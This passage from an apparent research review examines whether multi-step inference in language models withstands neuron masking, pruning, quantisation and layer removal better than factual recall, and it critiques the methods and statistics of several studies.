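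Neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained 30 million features to replace the model's MLP neurons. A feature works like a neuron but is active less often and is usually easier to label. For each prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly the features influenced one another and the answer, discarded the weak influences and grouped features with related meanings. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates other features that promote the names of capitals, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin". The graph also has a connection from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

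Lindsey and colleagues then inhibited the Dallas features. This weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those that promote capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the features that promote capitals made the model name something that wasn't a capital. They also suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, which they had found by replacing Dallas with Oakland in the prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

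The direct connection from Dallas to Austin is a second route to the answer, but it doesn't support the hypothesis, because it involves no intermediate result and so counts as recall. If the model still answered "Austin" without its Texas features, a memorised association would have made up for a failed inference. The Sacramento result shows only that the direct connection couldn't outweigh a strong signal for California. It's unclear whether the connection would be enough if the Texas features were merely missing, because the experiment set the inhibited features to negative multiples of their normal values rather than to zero.

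Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A method that discards weak influences will also tend to find few components. But the two-step structure appears in other questions besides the Dallas one. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) applied an automatic labelling method to 100 two-step questions, half with a US state as the intermediate result and half with a country, and found a group of features for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them.

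### The same steps in single neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers the same kind of question, using the model's neurons instead of trained features. They wrote 50 questions about state capitals. For the one about Dallas, they kept every neuron that accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. This left 257 neurons, less than 0.06 per cent of the 458,752 in the model. They picked out 23 that seemed particularly meaningful, based on automatically written descriptions of what each neuron responds to, and sorted them into six groups.

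| Group | Neurons | Did steering change the top prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Yes |
| State | 6 | No |
| Dallas | 2 | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | Yes |

They steered each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. The model's outputs changed in line with the groups' labels. For example, suppressing the two Texas neurons made the model name the capital of a different state. However, they chose a factor for each group, which makes an effect easier to find, and a factor of −4 is far more drastic than masking.

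Arora and colleagues also ran a test closer to masking on a single layer-23 neuron, the one with the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" group. They multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. For most questions, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron promotes capitals, so this presumably happened when they suppressed it. If so, suppressing one neuron can prevent the second step while leaving the result of the first intact. By comparison, the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B had their strongest effects on recall only with negative factors.

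Most of the other neurons in the circuit probably matter less. In *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, the full circuit for the Dallas question contains many groups of neurons related to other states and their capitals, which hardly affect the output. Intervening on one group related to capital cities made "Texas" the top prediction, with a probability of 93 per cent. Intervening on several other groups left "Austin" at 94 to 97 per cent.

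How well this inference would survive random masking depends on how many of its neurons are indispensable. At a masking rate of 0.1, the answer would survive 90 per cent of masks if it needed only the neuron in layer 23, but 9 per cent if it needed all 23 selected neurons. The steering tests don't show how many it needs, or whether the 257 neurons would be enough without the rest of the model. Arora and colleagues did test whether a small set of neurons was enough for a grammatical task, choosing between singular and plural verbs. About 200 neurons were nearly enough when the others were set to their average values.

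### Where the model uses the intermediate result

The intermediate result may be detectable in many parts of a model that don't use it. Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which never name the country. At the last token of the city's name, Shalev Merin replaced only the part of the residual vector that represents the country with values from a prompt about a city in another country. The answer changed to the other country's capital 79 percentage points more often than when a random part of the vector was replaced. Replacing the whole vector at that token changed the answer in 85 per cent of cases.

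The model therefore uses that position mainly for information about the country. Most of the information about the city itself should have remained, so any direct link from the city to its capital was rarely strong enough to keep the old answer.

A classifier could also identify the country at the last token of the prompt, with 92 to 100 per cent accuracy from layer 12 onwards. Yet replacing the whole vector there, in the layers tested, had no effect on the answer. Page found the same problem in recordings from monkeys, where neurons carried information about faces they didn't represent. Counting the places where a classifier can find an intermediate result would therefore make inference look more redundant than it is.

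*MicroLens* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B-it, where the state became readable before the capital in 92 per cent of cases. Swapping one state for another at the city's name usually produced the new state's capital. The same swap at the last token made the model name a state instead of a capital. In both models, then, the position of the city's name is a bottleneck for this inference, although many neurons may contribute to the vector at that position.

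Models don't always store an intermediate result in this way. Shalev Merin also used two-step sums, in which one equation gives b as the sum or difference of two digits and another gives a in terms of b. When the model answered correctly without writing b, the researcher replaced the vectors at all five positions between the equation for b and the token before the answer, at every layer. Only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of answers changed to the answer a different b would give, whereas replacing one of the original digits at its own position changed 88 to 90 per cent of answers. The model apparently didn't carry b forward as a separate value, although the experiment doesn't rule out a weak early signal for the final answer.

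When Qwen2.5-7B first wrote down the intermediate result b, replacing the representation of b at the written digit changed a in 81 per cent of pairs. Writing down a step can therefore create a new position on which the next step depends, and doesn't necessarily spread the intermediate result over many places.

### Inference that depends on recall

If a two-hop question needs two stored facts, damaging either fact should impair the inference. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) tested this with questions such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" To answer, a model has to recall which company made the car (General Motors) and who chairs that company. The test included only questions for which the model could recall both facts separately.

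For each fact, the researchers found knowledge neurons with a version of the attribution method that Dai and colleagues had used on BERT. They then set these neurons to zero while the model answered the two-hop question directly. The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent. For the last column, they instead zeroed as many random neurons as there were knowledge neurons for both facts.

| Model | Intact | First fact suppressed | Second fact suppressed | Both suppressed | Random neurons |
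|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 64.1 | 44.0 | 35.1 | 14.6 | 58.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.5 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 17.2 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.0 | 44.5 | 29.9 | 6.4 | 66.5 |

Amplifying the neurons for both facts corrected 31 to 38 per cent of the answers that had been wrong, compared with 1 to 18 per cent for random neurons.

The study did not zero the knowledge neurons of unrelated facts, so some of the damage may come from zeroing neurons with a general function, like those Balogh found in GPT-2. Llama 2 also lost 12 points when random neurons were zeroed, so it was sensitive to damage of any kind. But in the other two models, zeroing the selected neurons did far more harm than zeroing random ones.

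In Mistral and Llama 3, suppressing both facts reduced accuracy more than it would have if the two losses were independent. Mistral's accuracy fell to 69 per cent of its original value without the first fact and 55 per cent without the second. Applying both reductions to the original accuracy predicts 24 per cent, but the actual figure was 15 per cent. For Llama 3, the prediction was 19 per cent and the actual figure was 6 per cent. One explanation is that a shortcut can sometimes make up for one missing fact but not for two. The pattern did not hold in Llama 2, which did slightly better than predicted.

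To detect shortcuts, the study counted a fact as unused if its knowledge neurons were much less active when the model answered the two-hop question than when it answered a question about that fact alone. By this measure, 28 to 44 per cent of correct direct answers relied on a shortcut, usually by using the second fact without the first. When the prompt included worked examples of chain of thought, the share fell to between 2 and 11 per cent. These figures are rough because a model could recall a fact through neurons that the study hadn't selected.

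Chain of thought also gave some protection against suppression. When the prompt included worked examples, suppressing both facts eliminated 32 to 66 per cent of the correct answers, compared with 64 to 92 per cent without written reasoning. When the models were only told to reason step by step, the losses were smaller in Mistral and Llama 3 but larger in Llama 2. The study attributes the protection to self-repair, but written reasoning may also draw on other encodings of a fact.

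The hypothesis is inconsistent for questions that require two facts. The model must still recall both facts after neurons are masked, so masking should disrupt the inference more often than recall of either fact alone, unless the model can reach the answer by a shortcut.

### Selecting neurons for arithmetic

An early attempt to find reasoning neurons used arithmetic, which depends less on facts about particular people or places. Rai and Yao (2024), in *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought*, studied Llama2-7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They looked at which words each neuron's output weights promote, and asked GPT-4 whether these words matched concepts such as addition, division or logical connection. This identified 113 neurons, more than half of which promoted connecting words such as "then" and "therefore".

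The intact model solved 16.83 per cent of the problems. Adding random noise to the output weights of the 113 reasoning neurons lowered this to 4.54 per cent, while doing the same to 113 random neurons lowered it to 11.37 per cent. The reasoning neurons clearly mattered more in this test, but the comparison is flawed because a neuron's activation multiplies any noise added to its output weights. By Rai and Yao's figures, the reasoning neurons were about twice as active as random ones on the chain-of-thought prompt, so they would have put about twice as much noise into the residual stream.

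Rai and Yao also found that active reasoning neurons weren't enough for correct reasoning. When they replaced the numerical results in the prompt's worked examples with irrelevant words such as "Dawson", accuracy fell to 7.58 per cent, although the reasoning neurons were nearly as active as before.

The method worked badly on Llama3-8B, a newer model, where adding a little noise to 10 to 20 random neurons cut accuracy from 45.23 per cent to under 2 per cent. Rai and Yao suspect that the noise pushed the model outside its normal range of activity. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, because the intervention was so disruptive and much stronger models are available.

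### Scoring an answer that the model has already written

A more recent preprint by Himanshu Mishra, *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, examines whether one can measure a component's importance to written reasoning at all. It uses GSM8K problems and four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, all from the Qwen2.5 family or trained from it. Two of the models are distilled, meaning their developers trained them on the output of a larger reasoning model. A component counts as important if removing it raises the loss (the average of −log P) on a chosen set of tokens.

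Scoring the tokens of the final answer fails when the prompt already contains the model's chain of thought. Suppose the chain ends with "74 − 35 = 39, so they have 39 chocolates left". To give its final answer, the model only needs to copy 39, so removing a neuron that helped with the subtraction will hardly affect the score.

In all four models, the loss on answer tokens was between 0.00009 and 0.0036, so the models typically gave each correct token a probability of at least 99.6 per cent. Without the chain of thought, the loss rose by 1.24 to 1.65, and that probability fell to roughly 19 to 29 per cent. The chain therefore supplied most of the information needed for the answer.

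If an experimenter gives a damaged model the chain of reasoning that the intact model wrote and scores only the final answer, inference will seem to survive almost any damage. Testing the hypothesis requires either that the damaged model write its own chain or that the experimenter score the reasoning tokens.

Mishra shows how much this choice matters by ranking attention heads once by the answer tokens and once by the reasoning tokens, then removing the least important heads in each ranking. In the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, with 336 heads each, removing 40 or 44 heads using the answer-token ranking left accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 points lower than removing the same number using the reasoning-token ranking. The results for the larger models varied too much between runs to be conclusive.

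In each distilled model, a single attention head accounted for at least 97 per cent of the total importance score for the final answer. Removing only that head reduced accuracy from 60.4 to 2.6 per cent in the smaller model and from 68.8 to 1.4 per cent in the larger one. This could be evidence that multi-step inference depends heavily on one head, but the test didn't distinguish failures of reasoning from failures to produce a readable answer.

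### Redundancy and cancellation

Removing a single neuron, by contrast, changed the loss on reasoning tokens by a median of 0.000024 in the smaller distilled model, which has 250,880 neurons. That is about a quarter of the smallest effect the experiment could detect, which Mishra estimated at 0.0001 by adding disturbances about as small as rounding errors.

The rankings were also unreliable. Mishra measured importance separately on two halves of the problems and compared the rankings. The correlation between them (1 means identical rankings, 0 means no agreement beyond chance) was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30, 0.78 for groups of 100 and above 0.8 for larger groups. A list of the most important individual neurons for written reasoning would be mostly noise in this model.

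Mishra then took 50 groups of 100 neurons and compared the effect of removing each group with the sum of the effects of removing its neurons one at a time. Removing the whole group raised the loss in 45 cases, but the individual effects added up to a decrease in all 50. The group effect was typically about a tenth of the size of the sum.

Mishra attributes this to cancellation, not just redundancy. The table shows how the two differ for neurons A and B, with positive numbers meaning that removal raises the loss.

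| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Sum of separate effects | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both help independently | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A helps and B hinders | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

In the redundant case, only removing both neurons shows that they matter. In the third case, the neurons have opposite effects and neither can replace the other. Removing only A does harm, but removing both does not.

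The distinction matters for random masking because masking will often remove a helpful neuron and leave one that counteracts it. A computation spread over many conflicting neurons, as in the earlier example of 520 against 480, is therefore less robust to masking than one spread over the same number of interchangeable neurons.

However, cancellation can't account for all of Mishra's results. If the neurons' effects merely offset one another, their sum would equal the effect of removing the group, as it does in the bottom row of the table. The sum and the group effect can differ in sign only if the neurons interact. For example, removing one neuron might lower the loss by correcting a slight overconfidence, while removing a hundred would overcorrect and raise it.

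Measurement error could also explain the difference. Most single-neuron effects were too small to detect, and adding 100 of them would add up any error they share. Random errors alone would make about half of the sums positive, so 50 negative sums out of 50 indicate either a real effect or a consistent bias. Mishra also reports that the fast method for estimating neurons' importance failed its check against actual ablations of individual neurons. The evidence that single-neuron rankings are unreliable is therefore stronger than the evidence for cancellation.

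### Neurons that matter only for reasoning

Mishra also looked for neurons specific to reasoning by subtracting each neuron's importance on comparable text without reasoning from its importance on reasoning text. The table shows how much the loss on reasoning tokens rises after removing the neurons ranked highest by each measure.

| Share of neurons removed | "Reasoning-specific" | Generally important |
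|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.31 |
| 10% | 1.47 | 1.68 |

The reasoning-specific neurons mattered less every time. Mishra concludes that the parts that matter for reasoning are largely the ones that matter in general. When Mishra ranked attention heads by specificity on different sets of problems, the rankings differed from each other about as much as they differed from the ranking by general importance.

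The comparison between the two groups of neurons is weaker evidence than it seems. The generally important neurons were selected because removing them raises the loss on reasoning, so removing them should damage reasoning more than removing a group selected by any other rule. A test of specificity would need to compare how much removing each group harms reasoning with how much it harms other text. Han and colleagues compared domains in this way and found neurons whose removal did much more damage in their own domain than in others.

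The same experiment shows that importance is spread unevenly across the model's neurons. Removing random groups of neurons raised the loss by 0.007 to 0.085, while removing the most important 1 per cent raised it by 0.70, which doubles the model's perplexity on its reasoning. It may be impossible to rank single neurons, but a few thousand of them together matter far more than the rest. Some of these may be neurons the model needs for all text, like the critical units that Qin and colleagues found.

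All these neuron results come from a single-author preprint that tested one family of small models on one kind of maths problem. They are also measured by loss instead of accuracy, which can be misleading. In the 7-billion-parameter models, removing the set of heads that gave the lower loss did not always give the higher accuracy.

### Short chains and long solutions

The sparse circuits for two-hop questions and the diffuse importance in written reasoning may reflect the same kind of mechanism, measured in different ways. Arora and colleagues traced which neurons matter for one token of one answer, whereas Mishra averaged over all the tokens in many solutions. A neuron for Texas would matter a lot in the first test but would have little measured effect in the second unless Texas came up often. For example, if losing a neuron raised the loss by 0.5 at one token in 20,000 and had no effect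 elsewhere, its average effect would be 0.000025, close to the median that Mishra measured.

A long solution might therefore consist of many short computations, each carried out by a few neurons. GSM8K problems usually take two to eight steps. Suppose a solution has eight steps, and each needs a different set of ten neurons with no backup. Importance would be spread over 80 neurons, and most would look negligible on average. But at a masking rate of 0.01, only 45 per cent of masks would leave all 80 neurons intact, compared with 90 per cent for the ten neurons of a single step. Importance can thus be spread widely across a solution because each step relies on its own few neurons, and this makes the solution more fragile.

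Alternatively, each step may have several interchangeable routes, as the hypothesis assumes. Measurements of average importance can't distinguish these possibilities. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need to find the neurons that produce one written step and mask them, first alone and then with any likely substitutes.

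## When a model is damaged, does recall or multi-step inference fail first?

Importance scores can't show whether inference has more backup pathways than recall, but experimenters can damage a model and see which ability suffers first. In the dropout study, the models were guessing on the reasoning items even before they were damaged, but in other experiments the intact models could do both kinds of task. Scattered damage to the weights has mostly hurt recall sooner than logic, while removing whole layers has hurt mathematics sooner than knowledge. Arithmetic has been fragile under both kinds of damage.

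### Removing weight directions that few inputs use

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) deleted the parts of a model's weights that matter least for predicting ordinary text. They ranked these parts by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends upwards as the weights move in a given direction.

This ranking is useful because it averages curvature over many prompts. Suppose a thousand prompts all rely on one direction, each with a curvature of 2, and one of them also relies on a second direction, with a curvature of 100. Averaged over the thousand prompts, the first direction scores 2 and the second scores 0.1. A direction needed for only one memorised item therefore looks almost flat, even though that item depends on it heavily.

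To estimate the average, Merullo and colleagues ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix W, they recorded the inputs and the gradients, which measure how the loss responds to a small change in each output. They then found a set of input patterns vⱼ and a set of output patterns uᵢ that let them write W as a sum of pieces Cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ. Each piece detects one input pattern and writes one output pattern, with strength Cᵢⱼ. Its approximate curvature is

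λᵢμⱼ,

where μⱼ is the average squared strength of vⱼ in the inputs and λᵢ is the average squared gradient along uᵢ. The edit keeps the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for 60 per cent of the total, and sets the rest to zero.

The researchers applied this edit to the input weights of the MLP blocks in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, which has 32 layers. Perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 19.0 to 22.8. The table shows scores in per cent on selected tasks. The last column is the change in score divided by the intact model's margin over chance.

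| Task | Chance | Intact | Edited | Change relative to margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text | 0 | 99.9 | 3.4 | −97% |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 0 | 80.7 | 59.8 | −26% |
| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 0 | 78.0 | 64.8 | −17% |
| TriviaQA with a relevant article | 0 | 76.0 | 72.0 | −5% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0 | 67.5 | 44.7 | −34% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 0 | 29.2 | 11.6 | −60% |
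| Navigate | 50 | 70.8 | 62.4 | −40% |
| Web of lies | 50 | 82.4 | 82.8 | +1% |
| Boolean expressions | 50 | 76.4 | 81.2 | +18% |
| Logical deduction, five objects | 20 | 40.4 | 40.4 | 0% |

"Web of lies" is the closest of these to the puzzle about wugs and daxes. In each problem, a chain of people each say whether the previous person lies, and the model has to work out whether the last one is truthful. It can't do this by recalling a stored fact, and the intact model scored far above chance. The edit left this score unchanged but removed a quarter of the model's correct answers on PopQA, as we would expect if the hypothesis were right.

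The arithmetic tasks show the opposite pattern. The model lost a larger share of its score on GSM8K, which requires several steps, than on either test of recall. In one example, the edited model matched the intact model's reasoning word for word until it had to add 20, 80 and 160, and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised arithmetic problems or may need rarely used directions for precise calculation. "Navigate", which asks whether a series of steps and turns leads back to the start, also involves counting, which may be why the model's score fell there too.

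Some of the evidence that logic withstands damage is weak, because the intact model was already close to guessing on several of the 27 BIG-Bench Hard tasks that Merullo and colleagues tested. When it had to track objects that people swap, it scored 34.8 per cent with three objects, 20.4 with five and 15.2 with seven, where guessing would give 33.3, 20 and 14.3. The 4.8-point gain on Boolean expressions could also be chance, since the standard error with 250 questions is about 2.7 points. In the paper's example of improved logic, the edited model wrongly evaluates "False or not True" as true but still reaches the right final answer.

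The edit is also limited as evidence about random masking, because it deletes directions that few inputs use, and few inputs use any particular fact. It cut accuracy on who runs a company, one of the rarest relations tested, by 78 per cent of its original value, but changed accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, by only a few points. A random mask would not single out rare facts in this way. The result also does not imply that a fact depends on a few neurons, since each deleted direction can extend over thousands of them. Merullo and colleagues think that memorised text is probably highly distributed.

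### Pruning and rounding weights

Pruning permanently sets some of a model's weights to zero, usually to reduce the computing resources needed to run it. The share of weights set to zero is called the sparsity. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned models of 13 to 33 billion parameters and measured the sparsity at which each ability lost 5 per cent of its original accuracy.

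For questions the models had to answer from memory, the limit was 30 to 40 per cent sparsity, depending on the dataset. It was 50 to 60 per cent when the prompt contained the evidence, and 70 per cent when the prompt gave a made-up answer that the models had to use in place of the true one. At 60 per cent sparsity, the models could still learn a simple classification rule from examples in the prompt. Smaller models trained from scratch showed the same contrast, so it isn't specific to pruning.

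This is an early version of the claim that recall fails first, but the tasks that lasted longer than recall were copying an answer and learning a pattern from examples, neither of which tests multi-step inference. Raw accuracy also understates losses on tasks where a model can guess the right answer, such as sorting items into two classes.

In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) pruned models that write long chains of thought. The table gives their results for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. AIME is a hard mathematics competition. In FOLIO, the model judges whether a conclusion follows from given premises, and in Temporal Sequences it works out when a person with a given schedule was free. MuSiQue questions require several facts, which the model had to recall from memory in this study.

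| Sparsity | AIME | FOLIO | Temporal Sequences | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 | 13.0 |
| 40% | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 | 6.0 |
| 60% | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 | 0.0 |

At 40 per cent sparsity, the MuSiQue score had fallen by more than half, but the AIME score had fallen by only a tenth. The FOLIO score had lost 11 per cent of its margin above the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruning harms knowledge more than reasoning. By 50 per cent sparsity, however, the AIME score had fallen by 58 per cent, slightly more than the 54 per cent fall on MuSiQue.

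This result also rests on few questions. Judging by the scores, MuSiQue probably had 100 questions, so the fall from 13 to 6 would be seven answers. The other models can't confirm the result because they scored close to zero on MuSiQue before pruning. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, for example, scored 1 per cent. MuSiQue is itself a test of multi-step inference, and losing any one of the facts a question needs can spoil the answer, so a moderate loss of recall would be enough to halve the score.

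Performance on FOLIO and Temporal Sequences, which supply all their premises in the prompt, held up longer than performance on AIME and MuSiQue. Zhang and colleagues found that performance collapses earlier on harder tasks, which could explain this order even if the model represents facts and inferences in the same way.

Quantisation rounds the weights to fewer possible values, which changes nearly every weight but deletes none. Zhang and colleagues recommend it over pruning for tasks that need knowledge, arguing that knowledge depends on the number of weights. Their own figures support this only for mild rounding. In the 70-billion-parameter model, storing weights in 3 bits with a common method lowered the MuSiQue score from 13.3 to 4.7 and the AIME score from 65.6 to 46.7. Pruning half of the weights lowered MuSiQue less, to 6.7, and AIME much more, to 23.3. The 3-bit rounding therefore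 harmed recall more than pruning did, which suggests that recall depends on the precision of the weights as well as their number.

A smaller test in the same paper shows that the same damage can affect some reasoning tasks much more than others. Zhang and colleagues rounded a single matrix in the first layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama version to 3 bits. The model's score on AIME fell from 42.2 to 6.7, while its score on Temporal Sequences fell only from 81.5 to 80.4.

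A pruned reasoning model can also fail without making a mistake in its reasoning, by never finishing its answer. Part of the reasoning loss measured on benchmarks is this failure to stop. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) tested pruned models on competition problems that the intact models had solved. When sparsity rose from 50 to 60 per cent, a 7-billion-parameter model left 16.8 per cent of problems unfinished, up from 3.8 per cent, while the share with a finished but wrong answer stayed nearly flat. Some of the unfinished chains contained the correct answer, but allowing more tokens recovered at most three more correct solutions in any setting.

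### Removing whole layers

When researchers delete entire layers, mathematical reasoning usually fails before factual recall. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time. Removing certain layers reduced mathematical accuracy by up to 80 per cent, but no single layer was critical to factual recall. The pattern held in base models and in versions trained further with instruction tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning.

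If inference had redundant paths throughout a model and recall did not, one would expect recall to fail first, the reverse of this result. The result is reminiscent of the alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues found for facts, which often ran through much deeper layers than the primary ones. A fact with paths at several depths could survive the loss of any one layer.

Several of the same researchers then removed a quarter of the layers in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026). They report these GSM8K scores, including the best score after they retrained each damaged model on solutions generated by its intact version.

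| Model | Intact | A quarter of layers removed | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 | 0.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4 | 2.1 | 65.2 |

After more general retraining, the Llama model's scores recovered to nearly 90 per cent of their original level on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, but to only 63.4 per cent on tasks that required it to write a solution, program or summary.

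The gap between multiple-choice and written tasks is smaller than it looks, because multiple-choice scores include lucky guesses. If a model scores 75 per cent on questions with two options and keeps 90 per cent of that score, it falls to 67.5 per cent. Its margin over chance falls from 25 points to 17.5, a loss of 30 per cent, compared with the 37 per cent loss on written tasks. The correction is smaller with four options, where a fall from 60 to 54 per cent reduces the margin by 17 per cent.

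Shrestha and colleagues also checked whether the damaged models failed only because they could no longer write coherently. They asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?", whose answer is a single digit. These questions require two steps but no written reasoning. Removing a quarter of the layers lowered average accuracy to 29 per cent, while guessing among ten digits would score 10 per cent. A public model with half of Llama 3.1 8B's layers scored 13 per cent, compared with 58 per cent for the original, and further training on about 94 billion tokens did not repair its arithmetic.

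When the researchers removed single layers, some of the largest drops in GSM8K scores occurred even though the models still wrote fluently. In one solution, a damaged model correctly set out to multiply 32 chickens by 6 eggs, but wrote 364 instead of 192. Merullo and colleagues produced similar mistakes with a different kind of damage. In both cases the models failed at calculation, which puzzles about liars or daxes don't require.

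The format of the test matters at least as much as its subject. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both models on MMLU's exam questions in several ways. When they compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed options, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When the model had to write its answer, removing middle and deep layers also did substantial harm. The questions were the same, so the difference can't come from recall and inference using different layers.

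Their mathematics results show the same thing. On MathQA, a multiple-choice test, removing any one layer lowered Llama's accuracy by at most about 6 points. On GSM8K, where models write out solutions, removing any one of several layers from Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy by more than 50 points. The last layer was one of these, and removing certain single attention heads from it lowered accuracy by about 60 points. Mishra also found single heads whose removal eliminated nearly all correct GSM8K answers. The last layer acts on a vector that the earlier layers have already processed, so it may be needed more for expressing a solution than for finding one.

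Song and colleagues also compared science questions with and without a supporting fact in the prompt. Removing a layer, especially a middle or deep one, affected the model less when the prompt included the fact. This suggests that recall relies on those layers to some extent, even if no single one is critical.

### Disabling components chosen for each ability

None of the damage described so far was designed to target a particular ability. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) instead looked for components of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that were more active during one kind of task than the other, and disabled them.

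The experiment used 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts. A typical recall prompt asks for the capital of France. Its reasoning counterpart states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. Other reasoning prompts come from linguistics competitions. They give a few sentences in a language such as Chickasaw, a Native American language, with English translations, and the model has to work out the grammar and translate new sentences.

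| Components disabled | Recall | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for recall | −15% | −2% |
| Selected for reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random, same number | −2% | −2% |

Taken at face value, this is a double dissociation, which would be evidence that recall and reasoning use partly different components. It doesn't support the idea that reasoning is more redundant, because each ability lost about the same amount when its own components were removed. The random control comes closer to testing this idea, and the losses were equal there too.

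These results are only weak evidence. With 30 prompts, each answer counts for 3.3 points, so a 15-point loss is four or five answers. The paper doesn't give scores for the undamaged model, so it's unclear how far above chance it was on either ability, or whether the losses are percentage points or shares of the original score. The Paris prompt is also a poor test of inference, because a model that knows where Paris is can answer without using the premises.

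It is also unclear what the researchers disabled. They labelled 239 attention heads and 15 of the 28 layers as specialised for recall. Disabling all of these would surely have lowered recall by more than 15 per cent, so the intervention must have been much smaller, but they don't report its size. They claim that early layers serve recall and late layers serve reasoning, yet the layers they list as consistently specialised for reasoning are 1, 2 and 18, and those for recall include 19 and 25. The abstract mentions three model families, but they describe experiments on only one.

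Bahador (2025) used activation patching in *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* and reached a conclusion close to the hypothesis. Bahador trained GPT-2 further on 9,958 abstracts of medical papers on epilepsy, then gave it questions followed by a right or wrong answer and copied activations from the run with the right answer into the run with the wrong one. The score was the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's tokens, measured at the end of the text.

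For the question "What is IEDs?", patching the final output layer recovered 100 per cent of the difference between the two runs. Bahador infers that definitions are localised, but the final output layer produces the logits, so copying its output copies the score itself. Recovery would be complete for any question, whether the knowledge behind it was localised or distributed.

For a question about what certain brain signals are associated with, Bahador patched an earlier layer and reports 56 per cent recovery, which the study takes as a sign that associations are distributed. The score was −0.34 in the run with the wrong answer, 0.76 in the run with the right one and 0.43 after patching, so the recovery was

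(0.43 + 0.34)/(0.76 + 0.34) = 0.70,

or 70 per cent. A third result, which Bahador gives as 13.6 per cent recovery from a "convolutional" layer, has the calculation upside down. The score rose from −1.46 to −0.09 on its way to 0.13, which is a recovery of 86 per cent; 13.6 per cent is the part still missing. GPT-2 has no convolutional layers either. Its usual software calls ordinary weight matrices "Conv1D", and the dimensions listed match the input weights of an MLP block, the same kind of component as in the 56 per cent result.

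Even with correct arithmetic, the experiment could not have separated the two kinds of knowledge, because it patched different layers for different questions. Each published result comes from a single example, and the association question needs only one stored fact, so it doesn't test multi-step inference. The prompts already contained an answer, so the scores reflect how the model responds to text it has just read rather than whether it can recall anything.

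### Why the results conflict

Surviving scattered damage and surviving the loss of a layer depend on different kinds of redundancy. Suppose two abilities each have three separate routes of ten neurons, any one of which is enough. The first ability has all its routes in a single layer, and the second has one in each of three layers. Masking a random tenth of the neurons leaves each ability intact with probability 0.72. Removing the layer that holds the first ability's routes destroys that ability, while removing any one layer leaves the second with at least two routes.

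Multi-step inference may have fewer backup routes than factual recall. A component that performs the second step has to come after the first result is ready and early enough for later layers to use its output, so few layers can hold a backup. A fact that takes one step to recall can have routes at many depths. This would explain why mathematics is fragile when layers are removed but holds up relatively well under light pruning, though nobody seems to have mapped the routes for both abilities in one model to check.

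Pruning is also selective. The method that Jin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used removes weights so that each layer's output changes as little as possible on a small sample of text. Such a sample will contain plenty of grammar and everyday logic but few, if any, instances of a given fact, so the procedure preserves common patterns better than rare facts. The curvature edit is designed to do much the same. Part of the evidence that recall fails first may therefore reflect how the researchers chose what to delete.

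Long answers have the opposite effect, because one failed step can spoil a whole solution. A GSM8K score can therefore collapse even if no single step is more fragile than the recall of a fact. The single-digit arithmetic questions show that length isn't the whole explanation, but they test calculation, and other kinds of inference may not be as fragile.

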